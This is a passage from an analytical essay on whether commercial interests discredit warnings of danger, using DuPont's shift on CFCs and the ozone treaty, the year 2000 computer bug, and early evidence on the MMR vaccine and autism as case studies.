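In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. The loss was much faster and larger than anyone had predicted, so DuPont and the Academy had both underestimated the danger there.

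### DuPont changes sides

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reassessed the danger. CFC use was growing by several percent a year, as refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. Using models similar to those in a recent international report, they found that this growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The company's internal assessment was that production should not rise above its current level, and senior managers agreed. In September DuPont publicly backed international limits.

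The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. DuPont accepted the treaty but did not yet support a ban. It still said publicly that the science justified a limit rather than an immediate reduction. On 4 March 1988 its new chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

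Within weeks DuPont had dropped that position. Research flights had found chlorine monoxide, the compound in Molina and Rowland's reactions, in the air over Antarctica. In mid-March a scientific review called the Ozone Trends Panel, with McFarland as its only member from industry, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. By 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to move faster.

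DuPont's managers said they had simply followed the science. One of them, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects of the decision during the week they made it. Maxwell and Briscoe think this matters little, because the managers had worked out the commercial consequences two years earlier.

### The case for a profit motive

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that CFCs had become a poor business by 1986. The aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. Substitutes were likely to have much better margins. They were difficult to make, so few companies could compete, and the industry expected to sell them for five to ten times the price of CFCs.

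No customer would pay that while CFCs were still on sale. Heckert wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Only governments could create a market for them, and an American ban alone would have helped European producers, who could have kept selling the cheap product elsewhere. An international treaty solved both problems. Buyers had little reason to resist, because CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

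Other critics point to patents. Greenpeace's sheet quotes Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, who had presided over the treaty negotiations. He told *New Scientist* in 1990 that the chemical industry supported the treaty because it set a worldwide schedule for phasing out CFCs, whose patents had expired, and gave companies an equal chance to sell "new, more profitable compounds". Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* adds that DuPont identified the gas HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. The company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of an opportunity for "a billion-pound market".

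The expired patents help to explain why CFCs had become a cheap commodity, but not why DuPont changed its position when it did. American patents then lasted 17 years, so those on the original compounds from the 1930s had run out decades before 1986. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the decision, although they would have had reason to say so whether or not it was true.

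The 1980 patent raises the possibility that DuPont already had a replacement and backed the treaty to ruin its competitors. European producers suspected this in 1986 and feared that a technical breakthrough lay behind DuPont's announcement.

### Whether the substitutes were ready

In a reply published by the environmental magazine Grist, Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, rejected the story of a breakthrough in CFC substitutes. He wrote that chemists could list a couple of dozen plausible substitutes as soon as CFCs came under suspicion in 1974, but that knowing a molecule is very different from having a product. In 1979 DuPont reported that every candidate had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research. It said the same at an EPA workshop in mid-1986, having done no more research since.

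When the negotiators moved from a freeze to a 50% cut, Parson says, the American producers "screamed bloody murder". The important technical advances began in early 1988, after the treaty, and there were many, each for a particular chemical in a particular use. Parson thinks DuPont endorsed limits in 1986 purely in response to the evidence of risk.

Parson traces the breakthrough story to a 1993 paper, apparently one by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, that relied on executives at Imperial Chemical Industries, DuPont's British rival. If Parson is right, the best-known accusation against DuPont came from a competitor that had fought the treaty and had reason to portray it as an American trick. In a later paper, Maxwell and Briscoe mention the Europeans' suspicion but do not rely on it, and they describe DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited.

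To test the breakthrough story, Dugoua listed 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, then searched about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for their names. She found them in 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles, few from before 1987.

A rise after 1987 could simply reflect a general growth in chemical research. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with 28 industrial chemicals from a government list of air pollutants, which have nothing to do with ozone. She chose the ones whose patent and article counts had followed the most similar trends before the treaty. The method, called difference-in-differences, works as follows:

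effect of the treaty = change in counts for the substitutes − change in counts for the other chemicals

A weakness of this method is that it counts some documents several times, because 40% of the patents that mention one of these molecules also mention another. In a second analysis, Dugoua treated all 14 substitutes as one subject and compared it with a weighted blend of other chemicals that matched its history before the treaty.

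| Method | Extra patents per year, 1988–1992 | Extra articles per year, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Average substitute, compared with 28 other chemicals | 21 (almost 400% more) | 13 (576% more) |
| All 14 substitutes together, compared with a weighted blend | 84 (135% more) | 49 (177% more) |

The second row is the safer guide to the size of the effect, and even there the number of patents more than doubled.

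The timing of the patents bears more directly on the accusation that companies were hiding finished inventions. Applications climbed gradually after the treaty of September 1987, and the rise became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, applications should have jumped within months, because the treaty guaranteed a market and competitors were working on the same molecules. Patents mentioning HFC-134a, the gas in DuPont's 1980 patent, went from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990, so most of the work on it came after DuPont's supposed breakthrough.

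Dugoua's data do not rule out a smaller advantage. In the weeks after the signing, DuPont and another American producer, Allied, applied for several patents that later inventors cited heavily, so both probably had a head start on some technologies. Her estimates also include the effects of other events after 1987, such as the stricter treaty amendments of 1990 and 1992. She checked whether consumers' fears explained the rise and found that patents also increased sharply for nearly all the substitutes used only in industry. But the Ozone Trends Panel's findings could have persuaded industrial buyers too.

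These results weaken the claim that DuPont had a secret product, but not the claim that it expected to make money. A company can back a ban because it expects to beat its competitors to a substitute, even if none of them has started developing one. But the prospect of profit cannot be the whole explanation, because substitutes would have been expensive speciality chemicals in 1980 too, and DuPont fought the EPA's proposal that year. By 1986, scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, CFC use had grown, strict American rules were again a threat, and a treaty that would also bind European producers had become possible. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves say that the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation mattered alongside the company's economic interests.

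### From the profit motive to the science

Some writers went further and cited the profit motive as a reason to doubt the danger. In their 1992 book *The Holes in the Ozone Scare*, Rogelio Maduro and Ralf Schauerhammer denied that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer and argued that chemical companies stood to make a fortune from replacing them. Writers who argue this way use profit to explain why anyone would promote a false theory. Some people still repeat a shorter version, that DuPont needed a scare because its patents had expired.

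A producer's support for limits on its product is weaker evidence of danger if the producer expects to profit from a replacement. For example, a producer with nothing else to sell might support limits 30% of the time if its product were dangerous and 2% of the time if it were harmless. Its support would be 15 times as likely if the product were dangerous, a likelihood ratio of 15, and would raise a listener's belief in the danger from 50% to 94%. A producer that expected to profit from a replacement might support limits 60% of the time if the product were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were harmless. The ratio would then be 3, and the producer's support would raise the listener's belief from 50% to only 75%.

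DuPont's change of sides was therefore much weaker evidence that CFCs were dangerous than the same change by a company with nothing to gain, but it was not evidence that they were safe. Without a real danger, governments would have been under much less pressure to regulate, and DuPont would have had to persuade them to ban a useful chemical despite its own earlier reassurances.

The sceptics also made scientific arguments that deserve an answer on their merits. One was that volcanoes release far more chlorine than CFCs do. Volcanoes do release a lot, but mostly as hydrogen chloride, which dissolves in water, so rain removes most of it before it can reach the stratosphere. CFCs do not dissolve, which is why Lovelock found them still in the air. In 1986 scientists were still debating whether the ozone hole had a natural cause, and it was reasonable to be unsure. The flights over Antarctica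 and the Ozone Trends Panel's report left much less room for doubt.

The phase-out provided another test, because getting rid of CFCs should have made no difference to a natural hole. Production and consumption fell by more than 80% within about a decade of the treaty. According to the World Meteorological Organization's release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the amount of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has declined by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

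The ozone hole still varies a lot from year to year. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, about 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, 27% less than the average for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole, which averaged 9.6 million square miles, was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

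Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 ozone hole proves much alone, because weather helped determine both. A sceptic who cited the 2026 hole as proof that the treaty had failed would make the same mistake as a supporter who cited only 2025. Newman's estimate is more useful because it allows for the weather, though a determined sceptic would dispute the understanding of chemistry it relies on. He also says the hole has tended to form later in the season in recent years, which is a sign of recovery, although depletion began relatively early in 2025.

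The international assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continued. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme are due to publish the full version of its successor, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), at the end of the year. One threat to those dates is the use of ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, which the Montreal Protocol allows. Negotiators assumed that 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* describes a 2026 study by Reimann and colleagues that projects 3.6%, enough to delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

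The ozone warning was therefore right about the danger, and it was wrong to infer from DuPont's profits that the science was weak. It is harder to judge how well scientists predicted the size of the danger. They failed to predict the hole over Antarctica, and nobody can check the forecast of a 16% ozone loss, because it assumed that CFC emissions would continue.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a 1983 article for the magazine *Regulation*, the economist Bruce Yandle had described alliances like the one behind the Montreal Protocol. His example was the laws in parts of the United States that ban Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, which gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, have a financial reason to support the laws, which shut down their legal competitors for a day each week.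 Yandle thought that regulations supported by both kinds of group were especially likely to pass and to last.

In the ozone dispute, environmental groups were the Baptists and DuPont was the bootlegger. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend such alliances, which they call "the green and the greedy". They think some companies will always gain more than others from a regulation, and that environmentalists should seek out and work with those companies. Other writers use Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" as an accusation, including against AI companies that ask for regulation.

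Yandle's theory explains why laws pass and what they contain. A bootlegger's profits are not evidence of whether alcohol is harmful, but they are a good reason to ask why the law closes bars and does not target bootleggers. Similarly, DuPont's interests are most visible in the remedy it wanted. It preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. It also benefited when governments refused to require companies to license the new technology to developing countries, whose small producers could not compete in the new markets.

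DuPont also wanted its customers to replace CFCs with chemicals it could sell them. It planned to meet as much as 40% of the future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, which are similar gases that do less damage to ozone. In 1990 Bedsole cautioned Congress to be "sceptical about claims that technologies other than HCFCs are viable" in the near term for every use. He was probably right about refrigerators. But electronics companies, which had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's replacement. This destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

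Congress accepted the warning but not the whole remedy. In 1990 it limited HCFCs, with an eventual ban on the most widely used one. It also taxed the windfall that producers would otherwise have earned as CFCs became scarce.

HFCs such as HFC-134a contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a traps more than a thousand times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Maxwell and Briscoe reported in 1997 that some car industry executives doubted HFC-134a would be acceptable in the long term, even as manufacturers rapidly adopted it for air conditioning. CFCs trap even more heat, so switching to HFCs still slowed global warming. But HFCs also contribute to warming, which the companies selling them had little reason to emphasise.

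A critic in 1987 could therefore have said truthfully that DuPont wanted to sell its own replacements, and could have demanded independent research into their side effects, but CFCs would still have been destroying ozone. Governments did not agree to reduce HFCs in stages until 2016, when they adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. According to WMO, 164 parties have ratified it. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

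## Computer consultants and the year 2000 bug

In the 1990s, thousands of computer consultants warned that a fault in the way computers stored dates could cause chaos on 1 January 2000. They charged for repairing the fault, so they stood to gain from the warning, much as DuPont gained from the end of CFCs by selling the replacements. Businesses and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars, the day passed with little disruption, and many people concluded that the consultants had invented the problem.

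### A missing century

Early programmers commonly recorded only the last two digits of a year, so 1995 became 95. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, calls this a sensible decision in the 1960s, when storage was very expensive and data often had to fit on 80-column punched cards. Few of those programmers expected their programs to still be in use in 2000.

To work out someone's age, a program subtracts the year of birth from the current year. For a child born in 1995, a program with two-digit years does this:

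In 1999: 99 − 95 = 4

In 2000: 00 − 95 = −95

Some programs dropped the minus sign when they subtracted a two-digit year from 00. That would explain why payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin treated a child born in 1995 as a 95-year-old and denied the parents a family subsidy. Sorting by date also went wrong, because 99 is greater than 00. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept repeating its 11 p.m. news hour from New Year's Eve because the computer treated it as the most recent one.

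Storing years as two digits had already caused trouble for very old people. Peter Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks* describes Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who received an invitation to kindergarten in 1992, when she was 104. Someone had searched for children born in 1988, and the software used only the last two digits of the year. G.C. Blodgett's car insurance tripled when he turned 101, because the insurer's program read his age as 1 and charged him as a teenager.

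Programmers had two main ways to fix the bug. They could expand every year to four digits, which meant changing all connected systems together. Or they could leave the data alone and have the program read, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as the 1900s. This second method, called windowing, was cheaper but only postponed the problem.

### Errors and collapse

People who warned about the bug made two separate claims. One was that many computers would get dates wrong. The other was that these errors would spread from system to system until society broke down, with no power, banking or food deliveries.

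In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, published "Doomsday 2000" in a magazine for technology managers. According to Smith's *Y2K "Crisis"* (2023), he argued that the bug could cause massive disruption and a recession. In December 1997 Ed Yourdon, who directed an advisory service on the bug, told subscribers that the American government "will not finish its Y2000 project". He cited a congressman's projection that the Energy and Labor departments would need until 2019 to repair their most important systems, and the Defense Department until 2012. The projection was based on the assumption that the agencies would never speed up, and any reader could have questioned that assumption without knowing that Yourdon sold advice. When 2000 came, the government kept running, with minor faults such as delayed Medicare payments.

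Official warnings were more careful. In March 1999, a special committee of the US Senate reported that talk of the death of civilization was greatly exaggerated but that the problem was "very real" (quoted in Baptist Press, *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions*, 1999). That December, the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a United Nations body with World Bank funding, predicted numerous computer errors with only a moderate impact (Government Executive, 1999), which was close to what happened.

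### Who made money

Consultancies trained teams to find and correct date errors. Retired programmers came back at high salaries to work on COBOL, the language of much business software. Thomas was irritated that some were being paid to fix their own mistakes. Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar and filled local hotels with its staff to handle the work for General Motors in Europe. Other people sold books, lectures and emergency supplies.

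Nobody knows the total cost of the year 2000 bug. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, used the Commerce Department's estimate of $100 billion for the United States, but also listed estimates of $134 billion and $150–225 billion from two research firms. Its worldwide estimates were $320 billion and $500 billion, the higher one from a *Newsweek* journalist.

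Smith writes that after the quiet New Year, editorials and letters in business periodicals accused the experts of exaggerating the danger to scare companies into spending. Thomas recalls a growing feeling that the bug had been "a myth or a scam invented by rapacious consultants". The Conversation describes a similar suspicion that people had exaggerated the bug to guarantee "a giant pay day for programmers".

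The consultants clearly had a motive to invent the danger, but that doesn't show that they did, because somebody had described the fault long before anyone could make money from it.

### Robert Bemer's early warnings

Robert Bemer, an American programmer who helped develop COBOL, gave the best-known early warning. Time reported that he and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying in 1960 for four-digit years. According to his obituary in The Independent, he tried to get the government to declare 1970 "the year of the computer" to highlight the problem, and he published his first warning in 1971.

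Bemer's papers from those years are milder than these accounts suggest. In January 1970, American National Standards Committee X3's *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange* proposed that years normally be recorded with two digits, or four where necessary. That July, Bemer drafted a directive telling his colleagues at General Electric to adopt the new standards and store dates as six digits, with two for the year. He was worried about the order of the digits, and in August he complained to the journal *Science* that sorting files by date cost far more unless the year came first. His 1971 article in the Honeywell Computer Journal, *What's the Date?*, gave four digits as the standard form and urged "extreme caution" in shortening them for machine processing, but it did not mention the year 2000.

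A safer date for the timing test is therefore 1979, when he published "Time and the Computer" in the magazine *Interface Age*. Time calls the article the first widely published prediction of the crisis. He retired a few years later. According to the Computer History Museum, he founded a company called BMR Software in 1997 and eventually sold it. The company existed only to deal with the year 2000 problem, so its profits can't explain a warning he published 18 years earlier.

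By late 1997, however, Bemer was making a stronger claim. As president of BMR Software, he wrote of the "possible collapse" of the systems people depended on and compared the threat to the world wars. He may have become more alarmed as the deadline approached, but he now had something to sell, so his record from 1979 is no defence of the new claim.

Bemer's commercial interest is clearest in his comments on the remedy. In *A Chat with Bob Bemer* (Swaine, 1998), he said that expanding years to four digits "will never make it" because there was no longer time, and that windowing was flawed. His own product altered the compiled program instead of the source code. He was right that the fault existed, but the competing methods did not fail as he predicted, and windowing became the most common repair.

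### The case that most of the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin predicted in September 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argues that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems but that most of the money was wasted. He thinks organisations should have repaired the few systems that had to run without interruption and fixed the rest only if they failed, a policy called "fix on failure".

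Much of his evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official committee on the bug first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. In November a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Those countries had no serious failures. Small businesses had none either, although Smith reports that about a third of those in America had made no preparations.

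Quiggin also argues that people could have predicted this. Gartner, a research firm that advised companies on the bug, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. If so, there should have been about 1.9 times as many failures in 2000 and later years as in 1999 (65 divided by 35). Many organisations, some of them poorly prepared, began their 2000 financial year in 1999. Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed, so his best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even without more repairs.

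That is a good argument against expecting thousands of disasters, but a forecast of zero is too confident. Even if the expected number of critical failures in 1999 was three, there was about a 5% chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would then have been five or six. Gartner also expected the failures of embedded systems, the chips inside machinery, to cluster around New Year's Day, so a quiet 1999 was weak evidence about them. In late December 1999, card machines that checked dates four working days ahead did begin rejecting cards across Britain, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

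Quiggin had a separate reason not to worry about embedded systems. Changing a battery or losing power would reset the date, so any machine that depended on the correct date would already have broken down. Late testing supported him. The Senate committee had heard forecasts in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 the estimate had fallen to 0.001%.

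### Why managers paid anyway

Quiggin believes the money was wasted, mainly because people inside organisations had lopsided incentives. He accepts that a substantial group of people profited from the repairs but does not blame them, saying that they "merely amplified and took advantage of" an existing concern and did little lobbying.

Suppose a full repair would cost a company $5 million, and skipping it would carry a 5% risk of a failure costing $20 million. The expected loss from waiting is $1 million, so the company would do better on average to wait. But a manager who recommends waiting gets little credit if nothing happens and may lose their job if something does. Recommending the repair is safe either way, because people will credit the repair if nothing fails in January. Quiggin writes that society would have benefited from more sceptics, but that the sceptics would have borne most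 of the consequences of being wrong.

Company directors had the same reasons as managers to play safe, which also weakens a popular defence of the spending. Stephen Horn, the congressman whose projections had alarmed Yourdon, concluded in January 2000 that the federal money had been well spent because private companies had spent heavily too. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) quotes him as saying that "boards of directors would not permit" unnecessary spending. But by 1997, according to Thomas, most audit firms had told clients that they could not approve their accounts without assurance that critical systems would keep working.

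Quiggin thinks the fear of lawsuits made this worse in English-speaking countries and helps to explain why only they responded on a large scale. The Senate committee's report casts doubt on that pattern. It mentions analysts who believed that Denmark and the Netherlands, which are not common-law countries, had spent as much per person as the United States.

### A consultant's reply

Martyn Thomas argues that the quiet New Year was largely a result of the repair work. He is an interested party, having led Deloitte's international work on the bug for several years in the 1990s and later audited the repair programme at Britain's air traffic control service. But most of his examples come from organisations that were paying for repairs, not selling them.

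A report by the International Y2K Cooperation Center describes an aluminium plant that shut down on 31 December 1996. Its control software subtracted the number of days already counted that year from 366. Because 1996 was a leap year, the result on the last day was zero, and the software accepted only positive numbers. The shutdown damaged equipment and delayed production. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about the problem in time to override the same software, saving millions of dollars.

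This was a leap-year error, unrelated to two-digit years, so it is not evidence that the year 2000 would have stopped the plant. However, Quiggin wrote in the blog post *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that nobody had been silly enough to make embedded systems depend critically on knowing the date. The error is a counterexample, because at least one designer had made an aluminium plant depend on counting days.

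The food company Kraft tested 832 programmable controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. About 10% of them, or 83, used dates, and 4% of those, or about three controllers, had faults that would matter in 2000. Kraft said it would have to stop any production line with a faulty controller because it could not risk selling undercooked food. Thomas presents this as a sign of danger, but Quiggin could cite the same figures to show how much testing it took to find three faults.

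Chrysler's test is harder to dismiss. In mid-1997 the carmaker shut its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system locked up and "wouldn't let anyone in or out", its chairman said, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. A Swedish nuclear utility ran a similar test in 1998, and its reactor shut down.

These tests largely avoid the prevention problem, because they show what unrepaired systems would have done. They also pass the removal test, since Chrysler and the Swedish utility had no repairs to sell. But they do not show how long the trouble would have lasted. If an engineer could have unlocked Chrysler's gates in an hour, the company would have lost little money by waiting for the failure.

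Waiting is much riskier when nobody notices the failure. From January 2000, a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. Nobody discovered the fault until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

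Thomas also admits faults in his own profession. He writes that suppliers and consultants somewhat exaggerated the threat because they wanted to sell things, and often recommended replacing a system because that was more profitable than repairing it. Some suppliers forced customers into needless upgrades by refusing to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock. Repairs also caused failures. A faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the New Year.

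### Countries that prepared less

If Italy did almost nothing to prepare and had almost no problems, much of the American spending looks unnecessary. Defenders of the spending reply that other people's repairs protected countries like Italy. The Conversation makes this argument, citing software patches that companies released worldwide.

Some evidence supports this. Thomas writes that in 1996 repairs cost $1–2 per line of code and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. But automated tools cut it to a few pennies, so late starters could catch up cheaply. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their own foreign sites and influenced the countries around them. Many organisations abroad set their clocks back, which kept their systems running but left the fault in place.

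Experts had also misjudged how unprepared these countries were. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news story from January 2000, quotes Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre as saying that Pentagon analysts may have assumed the rest of the world did business the American way. The Cooperation Center later published estimates of spending in 1999 and used telephone lines as a rough measure of how much digital equipment each country had.

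| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

By this measure, Italy still spent half as much as the United States that year. But the figures leave out earlier years, when American companies had spent heavily, so the full gap was probably wider.

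Some failures abroad also went unreported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Germany and Australia, had listed no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website even though reliable news services had reported some there. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. They could have hidden small failures, such as a faulty invoice, but not one as large as a national power cut.

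Quiggin has two replies. If the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices that each needed inspection, American repairs could not have made Italian devices safe. And if borrowing other countries' work was enough, Australia should have done the same and saved much of its estimated A$12 billion. But if every country had waited, there would have been no tools or patches to borrow, which weakens his second reply.

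A patch also protects only the people who install it, so patches cannot explain why small firms that did nothing had little trouble. Thomas offers a simpler explanation, though without applying it to these firms. Many personal computers with the fault worked normally after someone set the date correctly once in the new century. The small firms could therefore wait for the fault to appear and fix it in a minute.

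The claim that other people's repairs protected the unprepared is therefore partly right, which makes the comparison between countries less useful to both sides. Comparing patients who took a drug with patients who did not works only if the drug doesn't affect the second group. American repairs affected Italy, so Italy's experience doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

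### What remains to be settled

There has been almost no serious evaluation of the costs and benefits. In 2005 Quiggin found none, and complained that Australia's official account ran to 17 pages without attempting a cost-benefit analysis. Twenty-five years after the event he wrote that little had changed. The Senate committee judged that the spending was justified, but it relied on testimony from 1998 and early 1999, and it had urged people to do more. Bruce McConnell, who was also judging his own organisation's work as director of the Cooperation Center, said that the bug would have "significantly disrupted everyday life" if left alone (USINFO (2000)).

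| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Many computers would mishandle dates in 2000 | Right |
| Society would break down despite the repairs | Wrong |
| Society would have broken down without any repairs | Unresolved, but unlikely |
| Repairing nearly everything was worth the cost | Unresolved |
| Consultants invented the danger | Wrong |

A breakdown was unlikely even without repairs, because few embedded chips had the fault and many of the errors that did occur in January 2000 took only hours to fix. Thomas himself says systems depended on each other less than people had feared. But nobody tested what would happen if thousands of large organisations had to compete for the same programmers to make repairs in the same week.

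Someone who dismissed the warnings because consultants profited from them would have been wrong about the software fault and roughly right about the predictions of collapse. Knowing about the profits would not have helped them tell the two claims apart, but the results of Chrysler's clock test and the tests on embedded chips would have.

To settle the dispute over how large the problem was, researchers would need large companies' repair records, with each fault classed by whether it would have stopped work, produced an obvious error or gone unnoticed. They could also restore old backups of unrepaired systems, set the clocks forward and time the repairs. Comparing Italian and American firms that used the same software would also help, if the comparison recorded which patches each firm had installed.

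The repairs could have paid for themselves without preventing a catastrophe. The $100 billion that the United States spent was about 1% of what its economy produced in 1999, and some of it bought new computers that companies would have needed soon anyway. Whether the full repairs were worth the money depends on how much more damage Quiggin's cheaper policy of repairing only the critical systems in advance would have allowed, and nobody has worked that out.

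## Vaccines and genetically modified food: when the interested party was right

Cigarettes, leaded gasoline, carbon dioxide and CFCs all proved dangerous, and even the year 2000 bug was a real fault. Anyone who believed every claim of danger would have been right about the basic problem in all five disputes, without considering who made the claim or why. To find out whether motives deserve attention, we also need disputes in which the alarm was false and the seller told the truth. Tobacco-funded research on e-cigarettes and quitting smoking is a small example. Childhood vaccines and genetically modified food are bigger ones, because their makers had a great deal to gain from public trust and many people distrusted them for that reason.

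### Twelve children in London

Critics charge that vaccine makers, and the doctors and officials close to them, hide the harm that vaccines do. The motive is real, since companies profit from each dose, and in the 1990s Britain's National Health Service paid family doctors a bonus for vaccinating enough of the children on their lists. Vaccines have also done harm. In 1992 Britain withdrew two brands of MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, because the mumps virus in them occasionally caused meningitis. *Parents' champions vs. vested interests* (Hilton, Petticrew and Hunt, 2007), a study of whom parents believed about MMR, concluded that the dispute had raised wide-ranging issues of perceived conflicts of interest and distrust of the people who provide health information.

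Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at a London hospital, started the dispute over the MMR vaccine in February 1998. He and 12 colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, describing 12 children with bowel symptoms and developmental disorders. The parents of eight said the problems had begun after the MMR injection. The paper suggested that the vaccine inflamed the intestine, which let proteins into the blood that then inflamed the brain. Wakefield told a press conference that children should have three separate vaccines instead.

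According to *How to Improve Research Funding in Academia?*, about half of the media coverage gave his claims the same weight as the scientific consensus, and about a third reported only his claims. In England, the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04.

A careful reader could have seen the paper's weaknesses in the week it appeared. *Vaccine Safety* points out that Wakefield's team did not properly compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children, and that the signs of autism tend to appear at about the age when children receive MMR. Coincidences are therefore common. Suppose a country has 600 vaccinated children with autism whose parents first noticed something wrong at random points in the second year of life. Even if the vaccine was harmless, about 50 of those families (600 divided by 12) would have noticed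 it within a month of the injection, so a doctor could easily find eight such families.

### Over a million Danish children

Other researchers began to contradict Wakefield within a year. *Does Vaccination Increase the Risk of Autism Spectrum Disorder?* describes a 1998 study that followed 31 children who had developed gut symptoms after vaccination, among recipients of about 3 million doses. None had developed autism after an average of more than nine years. This evidence was thin too, and in *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, Madsen, Hviid and colleagues (2002) called the case against a link weak because no study had included enough children to detect one.

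Their own study included every child born in Denmark from 1991 to 1998. Each Dane has an identification number, so the researchers could match family doctors' vaccination reports with diagnoses recorded by child psychiatrists. They did not rely on parents' memories, which a newspaper story can alter. They counted each child as unvaccinated until the day of the injection and as vaccinated afterwards, then compared how often the two groups were diagnosed with autism. Hviid later led a second study, *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), of children born after the first group.

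| | 2002 study | 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 537,303 | 657,461 |
| Years of birth | 1991–1998 | 1999–2010 |
| Diagnoses | 316 of autistic disorder, 422 of related disorders | 6,517 of autism |
| Risk for vaccinated children, where 1 means no difference | 0.92 for autistic disorder, 0.83 for related disorders | 0.93 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.68–1.24 and 0.65–1.07 | 0.85–1.02 |

The first study's result was consistent with an increase of up to 24% in the risk of autistic disorder. The second study had far more diagnoses, and its result was consistent with an increase of at most about 2%. Assuming the comparison is fair, that result is about 200 times as probable if the vaccine has no effect as if it raised the risk by 10%. The Danish researchers' failure to find any harm is strong evidence because they searched thoroughly, unlike the few independent scientists who studied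 leaded gasoline before 1950.

The comparison could be biased if, for example, parents who already had an autistic child refused the vaccine for the next one. That would raise the rate of autism among unvaccinated children and could hide a real danger. Hviid's team adjusted for having an autistic sibling and also analysed children with autistic siblings separately. They found no added risk either way, or in other groups that might have been unusually susceptible.

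The researchers were not completely independent. Several worked at the Statens Serum Institut, a Danish state body that made vaccines at the time, and one researcher on the 2002 paper worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American agency that recommends MMR. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company, helped pay for the 2019 study. Neither the institute nor the drug company made the MMR vaccine.

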